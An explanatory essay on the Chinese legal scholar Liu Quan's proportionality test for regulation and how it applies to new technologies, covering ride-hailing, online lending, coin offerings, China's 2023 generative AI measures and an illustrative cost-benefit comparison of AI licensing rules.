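# Liu Quan on proportionality in the regulation of AI risk

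## Who is Liu Quan, and what does proportionality require of a regulator?

Liu Quan (刘权) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the law that governs what state agencies may do to people and companies. He teaches at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing. Much of his work concerns the proportionality principle (比例原则), the legal rule that a state measure must serve a proper purpose, help to achieve it, burden people no more than needed, and do more good than harm. German judges and scholars developed the principle to restrain the police. Liu applies it to the regulation of digital business, where agencies often have to act before anyone knows what effects a technology will have.

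Little of this is specifically about AI. His fullest statement on new technology is *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (roughly, "The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation in the digital economy"; Liu, 2022). It lists AI with blockchain and big data as a source of new kinds of business, and uses self-driving cars and face recognition as examples. What the test implies for companies that build or use AI models mostly has to be inferred from a general theory of regulation.

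### Career and works

Liu was a visiting scholar in Hamburg in 2012–2013, received his doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Peking University in 2014, and joined the law school at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing that July, according to the university's faculty profile, *LIU Quan* (2016). The profile also names him as director of the Department of Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Law. Both the profile and the 2022 article list him as an associate professor, but his rank seems to have changed since then. Beijing Normal University's *Lecture on Principles of Lawfulness, Justifiability, and Necessity in Personal Information Processing* (2025), a report on a guest lecture that March, calls him Professor Liu.

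Liu worked through the principle roughly one requirement at a time. In a 2014 article he argued that the test should examine the state's purpose. In 2016 he tried to make the requirement of necessity more objective, and in 2017 he tried to do much the same for the final weighing of harm against good. He also translated German and English scholarship on the subject. In 2021 he examined whether cost-benefit analysis could make proportionality more precise, and the limits of that precision. His 2022 book is called *比例原则* ("The Proportionality Principle"), and he cites it as the source of the four-step test in his article of the same year.

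### From the German police to Chinese courts

In *比例原则的适用范围与限度*, a study of the principle's scope and limits, Mei (2020) traces proportionality to an 1802 handbook of German police law, whose author held that the police might use their powers only when necessary. The jurist Otto Mayer later turned this into a rule that police power must be proportionate. In the Kreuzberg case of 1882, the Berlin police had limited building heights in part of the city in the name of public welfare, and a Prussian high court ruled that the limit was unnecessary and went too far.

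The best-known case is the 1958 pharmacy judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The government of Upper Bavaria had refused to let an applicant open a pharmacy, on the ground that the existing one met local needs. The court found that the government had plainly overestimated the danger to economic order and public safety. Ye (2025), in *比例原则的基本观念及其普遍化*, an article on the idea behind the principle, applies the test to these facts as most scholars understand it. The government had a proper purpose, and keeping new pharmacies out could serve it. The refusal fails on necessity, because a new pharmacy does not by itself disrupt the medicine trade and the government had better means available. The weighing stage is then unnecessary, but it would also favor the applicant, whose freedom to choose an occupation would outweigh a harm that was unlikely to happen.

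The classic test that grew out of these cases has three requirements:

- **Suitability:** the measure actually helps to achieve its purpose. Mei treats this as a loose filter, which a measure passes even if it helps only in part.
- **Necessity:** among equally effective measures, the state chooses the one that burdens people least.
- **Balance:** the harm the measure does is in proportion to the good it does. Lawyers also call this proportionality in the strict sense.

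Chinese courts now use the test to review administrative penalties, coercive measures and expropriations. Some local rules also include it. In Jiangsu province, an agency that could achieve its aim in several ways should choose the one that best protects the rights of the people affected. The term also appears outside administrative law. In March 2020, Mei searched a national database of judgments and found it in 870 civil and 36 criminal judgments from 2010 to 2018, either because a party had argued it or because the court had relied on it. Song (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, uses proportionality to justify sorting activities by risk, with licences or bans for the most dangerous and filing or disclosure for the least.

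Mei thinks the spread has gone too far and would limit the principle to relations between the state and private parties. Contract and property law have their own tools against abuse, such as good faith, and in Mei's view a strict duty to do the least harm would restrict people's freedom to arrange their own affairs. Liu disagrees. In the 2025 lecture, as Beijing Normal University reports it, he argued that China's rules on personal data, which require a legitimate purpose and necessary means, are essentially proportionality rules and that they bind private companies. He based this partly on the power that platforms hold over individuals. If Liu is right, an AI company that processes personal data has to meet a version of the same test as the agency that regulates it.

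Mei also sees little room for proportionality in an emergency. In a war, officials have no time to compare measures, and the consequences of a slow response could be enormous. Mei thinks the test still applies to some extent in less extreme emergencies, such as the Covid-19 outbreak of early 2020. Sealing off the worst-hit areas while letting others partly reopen was, in Mei's view, an example of proportionality.

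### The question of purpose

The classic test assesses how well a measure works and how much it burdens people, but takes the state's purpose as given. Yu (2023), in *比例原则刑法适用的限度*, an essay on the principle's place in criminal law, points out that an agency with an improper aim could therefore pass by choosing a measure that is suitable, mild and balanced. Liu's 2014 article proposed adding a purpose requirement as the first step. As Mei summarises the case for this, Chinese agencies no longer just carry out aims set by a legislature but also write a good deal of law themselves, so someone has to check the purposes they choose.

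Mei rejects the proposal for several reasons. Whether a purpose serves the public interest is a question of legality, which other doctrines settle before proportionality applies. A measure that fails at the first step never reaches the comparison of means, which is the principle's strength. Reviewers who start with the purpose also tend to follow their moral instincts and blame the purpose for faults in the means. Mei borrows an example from the legal scholars Dai Xin and Zhang Yongjian. Some Chinese authorities record breaches of public morals as a mark against a person's credit and attach penalties from many agencies at once. One scholar had condemned this practice for its improper purpose. Dai and Zhang replied that promoting public morals is hardly improper and that the real problem is the coercive penalties.

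Mei's strongest evidence is an observation by Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, that almost everything passes German purpose review. This is a good reason to expect little from the purpose requirement in court, but it is a weaker objection to the version in Liu's 2022 article, where a regulator applies the test before writing the rule. That regulator has to decide how much safety to aim for and what to sacrifice for it, and can easily get this wrong even when the aim is legitimate.

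### The four steps

Liu offers the steps as a way to carry out regulatory impact analysis, a structured assessment of the good and bad effects of a planned or existing rule. He regards such analysis as proportionality applied to regulation, and recommends it to agencies that follow the Chinese policy of "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管), which gives new kinds of business time and room for error and ties intervention to the size of the public risk. In Liu's version the regulator should:

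1. Fix a reasonable purpose, taking account of the level of economic development, what the public expects, the cost of regulating and similar factors.
2. Choose measures that help to achieve the purpose, and make sure that the link between the two is real.
3. Among options that would achieve the purpose equally well, take the one that affects market actors least.
4. Use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether the harm the chosen option does is in proportion to the good.

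In the last step, the regulator weighs an option's costs, including public spending and losses to businesses, against the public interest that the rule would serve. If the option fails this step, the regulator must not adopt it.

The first step, which is added to the classic three, does more than screen out improper motives. Suppose a city wants to make ride-hailing safer, and a licensing scheme would prevent 100 injuries a year while a simple vehicle inspection would prevent 90. If the city's purpose is to prevent as many injuries as it can, the two options are not equally effective, so the third step cannot rule out licensing, and the outcome depends on whether preventing ten more injuries justifies the extra burden. If its purpose is to prevent 90 injuries, both options achieve it, and the third step rules out licensing as the more burdensome one. The level of ambition a regulator chooses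 at the start can therefore determine the outcome before anyone compares measures.

The third step protects market actors, mainly the regulated businesses. The regulator considers the people a product might injure when it sets the purpose of the regulation and when it weighs the benefits in the fourth step, so their protection depends on the regulator estimating the danger properly. For a new technology, that estimate is usually the least reliable figure in the analysis.

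A regulator who lowers the target because regulation is expensive, and then subtracts the same expense in the final weighing, counts the cost twice and will lean towards doing too little. Liu gives no rule for separating these two uses of cost. On the second step, he is stricter than Mei, who accepts a measure that only partly serves its purpose. Liu requires a substantive connection between measure and purpose, which should make it harder to defend a rule that mostly shows the public that something is being done.

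Liu uses cost-benefit analysis because numbers make options easier to compare, though Chinese scholars dispute whether it belongs in a test about rights. He accepts that the procedure still involves subjective judgment, so he argues that the regulator should publish the analysis, let affected parties and the public challenge it, and revise the decision as the risks change. Chinese law already contains parts of this approach. The rules on major administrative decisions allow the responsible agency to analyse costs and benefits where it sees a need, and the national regulation on the business environment requires a review of legality, necessity and reasonableness before the state creates a new licence.

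### The Jinan ride-hailing case

Liu illustrates the principle with what became known in China as the first ride-hailing case. Chen Chao had used an app to find passengers in Jinan. The city's passenger transport authority fined Chen 20,000 yuan and confiscated the earnings for running a taxi business without a permit. On appeal, the Jinan Intermediate People's Court agreed that Chen had done so but still ruled against the penalty. It reasoned that when something new meets social needs and encourages innovation, any judgment of its harm should consider how the public feels about it as well as the law.

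Liu accepts that the trips were illegal under the rules of the time, but he objects to the severity of the penalty. He argues that Chen's conduct did little harm to society in the context of the sharing economy. In his view, a heavy penalty failed to balance the authority's aims against the protection of a new kind of business, and it did nothing for the people who wanted the rides. Of the four steps, this argument concerns balance.

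One could probably challenge the penalty on necessity too, though Liu does not. Elsewhere in the article he recommends milder responses to minor breaches. Where the harm and the ill intent are both small, the agency can reduce or waive the penalty. It can also sign an agreement with a company that promises to fix its compliance problems, and decide on the penalty after a trial period. If one of these responses would have brought Chen into compliance just as well, the authority should have chosen it over the fine.

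The court's appeal to public feeling fits Liu's first step, in which the regulator considers what the public expects. I would be cautious about relying on it for other technologies.

Passengers know whether they like a cheap ride, but they cannot easily judge a danger that is rare or hidden. Liu warns that once a technology is established and has many users, the public may be biased against regulating it even when the harm is obvious and widespread.

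The case also concerns one driver's penalty, a much smaller matter than whether a city may require permits at all. Liu is less forgiving of the industry as a whole. Ride-hailing platforms at first let almost anyone with a licence and a car sign up as a driver, then competed through subsidies and price cuts. Looking back, he considers the early regulation of ride-hailing too tolerant.

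## When does Liu think regulation of a new technology goes too far?

Liu thinks the ride-hailing rules became too strict in 2016. Seven ministries required separate licences for the platform, the driver and the vehicle. Some local governments added conditions on the driver's household registration and education, or on the car's number plate and engine size. Liu thinks these requirements did not match what people needed. Drivers broke the rules on a large scale, and many ride-hailing cars were still operating illegally when he wrote in 2022.

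Liu offers no formula for when regulation goes too far, but his cases suggest two ways it can. An agency may fix its rules before it understands the business, or it may choose a much stricter measure than the danger justifies. It is hard to see, for instance, how a condition on drivers' household registration makes passengers safer. That condition would probably fail the requirement of suitability, though Liu does not apply his four steps to it.

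### Why agencies overreach

Liu notes that legislators wrote most existing rules for older industries, which the government knew well. New kinds of business change too quickly for the government to know them as well. Existing traffic rules are hard to apply to self-driving cars, and advertising rules fell behind when people began selling goods by livestream. If an agency stretches an old rule to cover a new business, it may stop something useful. If it doesn't and a disaster follows, its officials may have to answer for not enforcing the law. Some agencies respond by rushing out their own regulatory documents, often with faulty procedure or unreasonable content. When such rules are bad, enforcing them strictly makes things worse.

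Liu is particularly critical of advance licensing. A licence requirement can keep dangerous products off the market, but it imposes cost and delay on every firm, including those that would have done no harm. High entry requirements also weaken competition and create opportunities for corruption, since a firm with a poor product may try to get its permit through influence. More generally, Liu thinks one-way orders work badly when firms know more than the regulator, because firms have little reason to cooperate and many breaches go undetected.

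Some officials would also rather over-regulate than risk a later finding that they were too tolerant. This seems to me the most convincing part of the argument, because a collapse produces victims and an inquiry, whereas people seldom notice the absence of a service that an agency prevented. Liu says that harsher punishment for regulatory failure could therefore produce more bad rules.

### Stepping in too late and too early

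Liu does not advocate deregulation. He contrasts two attitudes to new technology, drawing on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and B. J. Ard. On the permissive view, the state should regulate only once a specific harm is very likely and serious enough. On the precautionary view, safeguards should come early because technological risks easily become real and may cause large or irreversible losses. Liu traces the disagreement to optimism and pessimism about technology and doubts that anyone can settle it.

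Liu leans towards a permissive approach at first. He thinks an agency should put off making rules and watch when it cannot tell where a business is heading. But it should act promptly once it is convinced that the market has failed or is about to fail, even if no damage has occurred yet.

Liu's clearest example of too little caution is peer-to-peer lending, in which online platforms match individual lenders with borrowers. China's first platform opened in 2007. In the early years of internet finance, many businesses needed no licence, and some did not have to register. Lending platforms multiplied, some were used for fraud or illegal fundraising, and in 2018 a wave of failures left investors with heavy losses. Liu says that, judging by the result, the regulators were too tolerant, but that the right moment to intervene was very hard to identify at the time. That is fair to the officials,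 but it doesn't explain what should have prompted them to act in, say, 2012.

A year before those failures, regulators had taken the opposite course with initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens. The central bank and six other agencies ordered all such offerings to stop immediately. Liu accepts that criminals can use them for fraud and money laundering, but he thinks they also gave blockchain start-ups a quick source of finance. He points out that other countries distinguished between types of offering. Germany looked at each token and its business model, the United States treated offerings that met certain conditions as public sales of securities, and Singapore and Australia classified tokens by the rights they gave buyers. Liu concludes that a blanket ban may not have been the most suitable measure.

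Liu's comparison shows that milder options existed. To establish that the ban was unnecessary, he would also have to show that these options protected investors about as well, but he gives no figures on fraud or losses in those countries. A regulator that doubted its ability to tell honest offerings from dishonest ones could still defend the ban.

Liu asks whether China had been too tolerant of facial recognition and whether it should now tighten its rules further, but he leaves both questions open. The technology helps with public security and administration, but a face directly identifies a person, who can't change it if the data leaks. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave facial data strict protection, and San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using the technology in 2019. China had no dedicated rules until mid-2021, when the Supreme People's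 Court issued an interpretation on civil cases about facial data. A month later the legislature passed a personal information law that treats such data as sensitive. By then companies and agencies had already collected a great deal of it.

I think facial recognition is a harder case for Liu's default than lending is. A late rule can restrict new collection and order deletion, but it cannot recover copies that have already leaked. When harm is irreversible, there is a good argument for acting on weaker evidence.

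Liu also gives two examples of success. When WeChat, the messaging and payment app, raised worries about online speech and mobile payments, the government chose to watch before regulating, and a large industry grew up around the app. Bike sharing led to badly parked bikes and put users' deposits at risk, and in 2017 ten ministries issued guidance that let the business continue under rules. Liu credits the policy with both outcomes. The examples show that waiting can turn out well, but they don't show that earlier rules would have stopped either business from growing.

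### How long should a regulator wait?

The policy was meant from the start to be lenient only in some cases. In May 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies to monitor online businesses they could not yet judge while giving them room, and to regulate strictly where the potential risk was large. The phrase "inclusive and prudent" followed in 2017, and since January 2020 the national regulation on the business environment has required this approach for new technologies and industries.

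Regulators wait mainly by setting an observation period, during which they monitor a new kind of business before imposing specific rules or penalties. Under State Council guidance from 2019, agencies must deal with problems as they arise during the period, and may neither ban the business outright nor leave it alone. The length depends on the business and on how capable local enforcement is. In 2018, Jilin province's market regulator set a period of one to two years for new businesses. Laoshan, a district of Qingdao, set the same period in 2020, mainly for firms that fit its industrial policy. Many local governments allow no observation period for anything that the law expressly prohibits or that endangers public safety or people's lives and health.

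Liu would end the waiting period early if the regulator came to understand where the business is going and what risks it carries, or if the business crossed a safety limit. Regulation should then begin at once. He is concerned that late intervention may have little effect or become impossible.

The conditions are sensible but leave a lot to the regulator. Liu does not say how much evidence counts as understanding a risk, or who sets the safety limit. The local periods also seem to apply to each firm rather than to a technology as a whole. A start-up founded in the tenth year of an industry could then receive the same two-year period as the first one, even though regulators should know far more by then. Two years is also long enough for a firm to grow very large.

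### Trials and leniency

When regulators can't learn enough about a technology by observing it from outside, Liu recommends experiments. In a regulatory sandbox, firms apply to test a product under relaxed rules without fear of severe penalties, while the regulator follows the test and adjusts its requirements. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015. China's central bank began a pilot for financial technology in 2019, with trials in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere, and five agencies started a pilot for vehicle safety in February 2022. The firm saves on compliance costs, and the regulator learns what the product does before writing a general rule.

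An agency that runs a sandbox works closely with the firms it supervises and may come to share their views. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Liu acknowledges that sandboxes are more exposed to it. He proposes that an independent third party evaluate the results. He does not discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator, who could have the same bias if they depend on the agency or the industry for work.

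Outside the sandbox, he would combine leniency for minor breaches with rewards for compliance, such as money, public recognition or lighter duties. China moved in this direction with its 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties, which lets agencies waive penalties for some first offenders and has similar provisions for harmless breaches and for firms that were not at fault. Several provinces and cities publish lists of breaches that qualify for leniency, and Shanxi province's list covers 81 kinds of penalty.

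Such leniency has a drawback. Song, who has written about sorting activities by risk, warns that regulators who focus on the greatest dangers may neglect the small ones. A breach that is trivial at one firm may matter once thousands of firms copy it.

Liu would extend similar tolerance to officials, since they over-regulate partly out of fear of blame. Party guidance from 2018 distinguishes mistakes made through inexperience from knowing violations, experiments in unsettled areas from defiance of an explicit ban, and honest errors from those made for private gain. The business-environment regulation lets agencies reduce or waive liability for some failed experiments, but Liu finds the provision too abstract and wants detailed procedures to prevent abuse. In *论监管科技的双层容错机制*, a proposal on error tolerance for financial regulators, Xu (2024) also puts procedure first and asks for precision in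 deciding who is accountable. I think that precision is essential, because the officials who let peer-to-peer lending grow could all have said they were making room for innovation.

### Who checks the regulator?

All these tools give agencies more discretion, and Liu regards this as a serious problem with the policy. Because "inclusive and prudent" is a vague legal standard, two agencies can treat the same breach differently, and local protectionism can widen the gap. Companies then cannot predict how they will be treated, which discourages investment much as a strict rule would.

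The published lists help because firms can look up when leniency applies. But they work best for familiar breaches, and a new technology is likely to produce unfamiliar ones. For those, Liu relies on outside review and public challenge. He thinks public challenge matters even more here because disputes over new technology are often about values. Reviewers should check whether the agency had the authority to make the rule and whether it has created an improper licence. A separate competition review examines whether a measure restricts market entry, the movement of goods, or firms' costs and conduct. It is meant to stop an agency from protecting favored companies in the name of tolerance.

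The courts are the last safeguard. When someone challenges a penalty, a court can also examine the agency document behind it, and Liu wants judges to consider whether the decision was reasonable as well as lawful. This protects better against too much regulation than against too little. Chen, the Jinan driver, had a fine to challenge, but a lender who loses money on an unsupervised platform usually has no penalty or order to bring to court.

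### How has the policy worked locally?

Lu (2024), in *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, a study of the policy's legal theory and practice, finds that local governments often fail to balance tolerance with caution. Lu attributes this to the logic of a "developmental state", a state organized around economic growth, and argues that the policy needs both mature administrative law and a capable administration. The observation periods partly support this. Laoshan's observation period favors firms that fit industrial policy, and many other places look for firms with good growth prospects. Neither criterion helps much in judging whether a firm's risks are unknown or small.

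Two economists, Xing and Cheng (2024), offer a related explanation in *允许先行先试还是一刀切禁止?* (roughly, "Allow early trials or ban across the board?"). They argue that a state with weak capacity can only let informal businesses run or ban them all, while a strong one can permit early trials and still prevent exploitation. If they are right, the shift from near-total freedom for online lenders to a total ban on coin offerings may have depended less on officials' attitudes than on what the agencies could supervise. Even an agency that agrees with Liu will find it hard to follow his advice if it lacks people who can monitor firms, run trials and analyse costs.

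*包容审慎监管视角下平台经济竞争失序的法治应对* (2024), an article on disorderly competition in the platform economy, attributes much of the sector's fast growth to the policy. But it also finds that the industry ministries paid too little attention to competition law. Platforms abused their position over the businesses that used them, blocked links to rival services and bought up potential competitors. Liu's competition review would not have caught most of this, because it examines the actions of agencies rather than companies.

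### The same dispute over AI

Other scholars have applied the policy to AI more directly than Liu did in 2022. *人工智能产业的包容审慎监管* (2024), an article on regulating the AI industry, proposes sandboxes as the main mechanism. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), a *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommends sandboxes and tolerance for error in AI legislation. Zhi would keep making rules for particular fields and delay a general AI law until lawmakers understand the technology and its uses well enough. Firms are making complaints similar to those Liu reported about licensing. A group at Zhejiang University published a draft AI law in October 2026 intended to address duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small companies, according to 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

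The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more worried about delay. She thinks that China's lenient approach may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, but that regulation could fall behind and lead to accidents or even disasters. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu observes that the wider effects of many new things become visible only after about ten years, and recommends that AI legislation move fast in small steps. If ten years is about right for AI, a two-year observation period will often end before regulators know what to look for. They would then have to choose between extending the period and writing a rule they expect to revise.

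## Which duties would the test justify for AI developers and deployers?

No text by Liu on AI legislation, risk levels or the duties of AI companies has turned up, so this section applies his general test, and he might not accept the results. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which govern chatbots, image generators and similar services, are a good test case. Regulators published a strict draft that April and a much milder final text three months later.

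### What changed between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that polices online content, wrote the draft. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (roughly, "The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), compares the two texts in detail. The draft covered the development of generative AI and its use to serve the public in China. Output had to reflect "core socialist values" and be true and accurate. Companies had to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. They also had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch, label AI content, ask users for their identities, discourage over-reliance on the product, and disclose information about data and algorithms that might affect users' choices.

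Seven agencies issued the final text in July. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. It requires effective measures to improve the quality of training data instead of a guarantee of that quality. It also relaxes the disclosure duty and drops the identity check. Dropping the check may have changed little, because the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to ask for identities. The text adopts inclusive and prudent regulation as a principle and calls for supervision graded by type and level of risk.

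Article 17 of the final text requires the security assessment and the algorithm filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This category comes from 2018 rules aimed at services such as blogs and chat.

### Do the measures pass?

Liu attributes overregulation largely to officials' ignorance of new businesses and fear of blame, but ignorance does not explain the April draft well. Kawashima sees signs of careful preparation in the draft, such as separate provisions on pre-training and on human labelling of data, and thinks it mainly served the agency's job of managing public opinion. By July the ministries for economic planning, science and industry had joined in, and the measures cited the law on scientific and technological progress as a further legal basis. In Liu's terms, the agencies had revised the purpose, which the test examines first, and milder duties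 followed from that.

The guarantee on training data is hard to defend on suitability. A model trained only on true statements can still combine them into a false one, and no developer can check billions of pages. Better data probably helps somewhat, so the July wording is easier to justify. But Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the final measures offer the Chinese public little protection, and that they help the industry by giving it information and coordinating its efforts. If so, they may fail suitability as safety rules even though they burden developers fairly lightly.

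The necessity requirement supports the exemption for systems that never reach the public, at least if the aim is to keep harmful content away from people. Regulating a laboratory's unreleased chatbot would add costs and prevent almost none of that harm. The exemption is less convincing for other dangers, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or a company could use one internally to decide which employees to dismiss.

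The threshold for security assessments has a similar weakness. A public chatbot that discusses the news may need an assessment, while a hospital's internal tool for suggesting drug doses falls outside the measures, though medical rules may cover it. The threshold makes sense as a way to control online opinion, but preventing injuries would require one based on what a system does and how badly it could fail.

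### Who should carry which duty?

The measures place most duties on the "provider", meaning whoever offers the service, including through a programming interface. A provider may have trained its own model or may rent one from a competitor. Liu's necessity requirement suggests dividing the duties more finely. If the developer and the deployer could reduce a risk equally well, the duty should fall on whichever can do it at lower cost. If only one of them can reduce the risk, giving the duty to the other fails the suitability requirement.

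Suppose a bank buys a model to screen loan applications. The developer chose the training data and can test whether the model treats similar applicants differently because of their sex or home region. If a hundred banks use the same model, one thorough test by the developer costs far less than having each bank repeat it. But only the bank knows who its applicants are, what score leads to a refusal, and whether an employee reviews the result. The proportionality test would justify requiring the developer to test the model, correct known faults and tell customers about its limits. It would also justify requiring the bank to check the model on its own applicants, tell them that it uses AI, offer human review and report serious errors to the developer.

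The April draft's duties divide along the same lines. The developer can better control the quality of training data and the instructions for people who label it. The company running the service can more easily discourage over-reliance and respond to misuse. What the developer can do also depends partly on how it releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Once people can download the model, the developer loses most of that control, so its duties have to focus on testing and safeguards before release.

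Many companies fall between developer and deployer because they adapt someone else's model to a particular field. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范*, a study of generative AI regulation by a different Liu, separates foundation models, specialised models and finished services, and proposes tracing responsibility back through these layers. This suits the necessity requirement, because a company that retrains a general model to give medical advice should test that advice but need not repeat every test of the original model.

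Chinese scholars' proposals for a general AI law also distinguish these roles. The 2023 expert draft that DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* covers the development, provision and use of AI, and requires that people remain able to supervise and control it. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 draft from a group including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. In the July 2026 *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi Zhenfeng says that defining the boundaries between these three groups' liabilities more clearly is one of the priorities for the next three to five years.

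### Licensing models or licensing uses

An invented example applies the last two steps to a choice between regulating developers and regulating deployers. All figures are in millions of yuan a year. Expected harm is damage multiplied by its probability, which is roughly how Song defines risk.

- **Rule A** requires developers to obtain a licence for every model. It costs 90 and cuts expected harm by 60.
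- **Rule B** requires deployers to obtain a licence for high-risk uses only. It costs 30 and cuts expected harm by 58.

The necessity test does not settle the choice between Rule A and Rule B, because it compares only equally effective measures and Rule A prevents slightly more harm. The balancing test favors Rule B, which produces a net gain of 28, while Rule A produces a net loss of 30.

The comparison can change if there is also a possible disaster that would cost 5,000, such as a criminal using a model to shut down a city's power grid. Rule A prevents it entirely. Rule B reduces the risk by only a fifth, because the criminal will not apply for a licence. If the disaster's yearly probability is p, Rule A is worth 5,000p − 30 and Rule B is worth 1,000p + 28. Rule A is better when 4,000p exceeds 58, which means p is above 1.45%, or about one disaster every 69 years.

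| Yearly probability of disaster | Net value of Rule A | Net value of Rule B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | −30 | +28 |
| 0.5% | −5 | +33 |
| 1% | +20 | +38 |
| 1.45% | +42.5 | +42.5 |
| 3% | +120 | +58 |

A regulator should also look for a third option. Suppose Rule C keeps the licences for high-risk uses and adds them for only the few most capable models. It costs 45, cuts ordinary harm by 58 and prevents 90% of the disaster risk. Rule C would be better than Rule B if the probability of disaster were above about 0.43%, and better than Rule A if it were below 8.6%. These figures are as arbitrary as the others, but they show why a strict duty on a small group of developers can be proportionate when the same duty on every developer is not.

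### Does cost-benefit analysis sharpen the test or replace it?

At a probability of 1%, Rule A does more good than harm, so it could pass the balance requirement. Rule B has a greater net benefit, so a cost-benefit analyst would choose it. An official applying proportionality could adopt either rule, because neither necessity nor balance requires the option with the greatest net benefit.

In his 2017 article, *均衡性原则的具体化*, Liu criticises the balance requirement for inviting subjective judgments and reasoning backwards from a preferred result. He proposes using cost-benefit analysis to calculate the ratio of public benefit to harm for the least harmful measure, and judging whether that ratio is acceptable. He also wants to combine the decision-maker's calculations with the views of affected parties. His later work accepts that there are limits to how precise such calculations can be.

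Liu's ratio is for judging a single measure, and it can mislead a regulator who uses it to choose between several. At a disaster probability of 3%, Rule A yields 210 million yuan in benefits for 90 million in costs, a ratio of about 2.3. Rule B yields 88 million for 30 million, a ratio of about 2.9. Rule B has the higher ratio even though Rule A's net benefit is 62 million yuan greater. Rule A has the higher ratio only when the probability exceeds 5.7%.

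Dai Xin and Zhang Yongjian (who publishes in English as Yun-chien Chang) would go much further than Liu. In *比例原则还是成本收益分析* (2018) ("Proportionality or cost-benefit analysis"), they call proportionality at most an incomplete cost-benefit analysis, because it leaves out some costs and benefits that a decision-maker should consider. They say that its mechanical four-step procedure easily misleads lawyers. In their view, courts may be able to use it to limit their own discretion, but legislators and agencies should use cost-benefit analysis to choose policies. They made this case to an international audience in *The limited usefulness of the proportionality principle* (Chang and Dai 2021).

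Anne Peters wrote one reply and Caviedes and Urbina (2021) another, in *Cost-benefit analysis in rights adjudication*. According to Dai and Chang (2021), in *Cost-Benefit Reasoning Versus Proportionality*, all three concede that proportionality has shortcomings but deny that cost-benefit analysis does the same job better. Ye offers a reason to keep the two methods separate: proportionality aims for the best balance between rights, or between rights and the public interest, while cost-benefit analysis aims for the greatest total welfare. A facial recognition system might save millions of passengers a minute each and lead to the wrongful arrest of a few. The total benefit could outweigh the total harm without justifying the harm to those few people.

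Dai and Zhang have the better argument about how to choose between Rules A, B and C. The regulator needs to know which rule does the most good, and a sequence of pass-or-fail tests can miss that rule. Liu's version comes close to theirs because its last step includes cost-benefit analysis, but he would need to say explicitly that the regulator should compare the net benefits of all the options that passed the earlier steps.

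Replacing proportionality entirely with cost-benefit analysis would cause problems when a rule is later reviewed. A decision of the National People's Congress Standing Committee now lists proportionality among the matters its reviewers should focus on (Wang Xu, 2024). A State Council regulation on AI might therefore have to satisfy the test even if its drafters had used only cost-benefit analysis.

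### When nobody knows the probability

Neither method can supply the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert puts it at 0.1% a year and another at 10%, the example supports Rule B on the first estimate and Rule A on the second. The probability at which Rule A overtakes Rule B, 1.45%, also depends on the other assumptions. It would rise to about 3.9% if Rule A prevented only half the disaster risk, and fall to 0.145% if the disaster cost 50,000 instead of 5,000.

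Calculating the probability at which the answer changes still helps. Experts who cannot agree on the exact probability may agree that it is well below or well above 1.45%. If they don't, the regulator has to decide how much to pay to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. Mei doubts that proportionality suits emergencies, but a possible AI disaster is an awkward case for this view. Regulators may have years to compare the options and still lack the figure that matters most.

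Developers can narrow the uncertainty because they have the closest access to the model. Suppose the yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. A regulator who doesn't know which figure is correct should pick Rule A over Rule B, for an average gain of 107.5 million yuan. If testing revealed the correct figure, the regulator could pick Rule B at 0.5% and Rule A at 5%, for an average gain of 126.5 million yuan. A perfect test would be worth up to 19 million yuan for a single year's decision. Real tests are less reliable and worth less, but this is still a strong argument for making developers of the most capable models test for dangerous abilities and report the results, even before anyone can justify a licence.

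### China's lawmaking in 2026

China has no general AI law yet. In a legislative plan published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI and called for rules on data, computing power, algorithms, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee's plan of the same day was more cautious. According to *Legal Daily*, it listed AI among the projects for research and drafting, to be deliberated when circumstances allow.

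In early November, *Beijing News* reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Justice Ministry, speaking at a Beijing seminar on international commercial law, had called for progress on AI legislation.

Dai, the critic of proportionality, has also advised on the legislation. In the *Legal Daily* interview, Dai recommends a framework law that specifies which values the whole industry must take seriously, who decides each question, and by what procedure. Dai would also set minimum safety standards and leave companies moderate room for trial and error above them. Fixed minimums are simpler than a new cost-benefit analysis of every product, and regulators could use them while the probabilities remain unknown.

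In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on what an AI law should aim for, Wang Yi (2026) finds that China's scattered rules leave some risks unregulated and subject others to duplicate supervision. The Zhejiang University draft tries to deal with the duplication and ease the burden on small firms. According to 财新网, it also addresses the use of illustrators' work for AI training, liability for a language model's mistakes, and evidence for victims of face-swapped videos.

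Liu's test strongly supports removing duplicate reviews. If a second agency made deployers repeat the review required by Rule B, the cost would double to 60 while the reduction in ordinary harm stayed at 58, making a worthwhile rule slightly harmful. One shared review would protect the public just as well.

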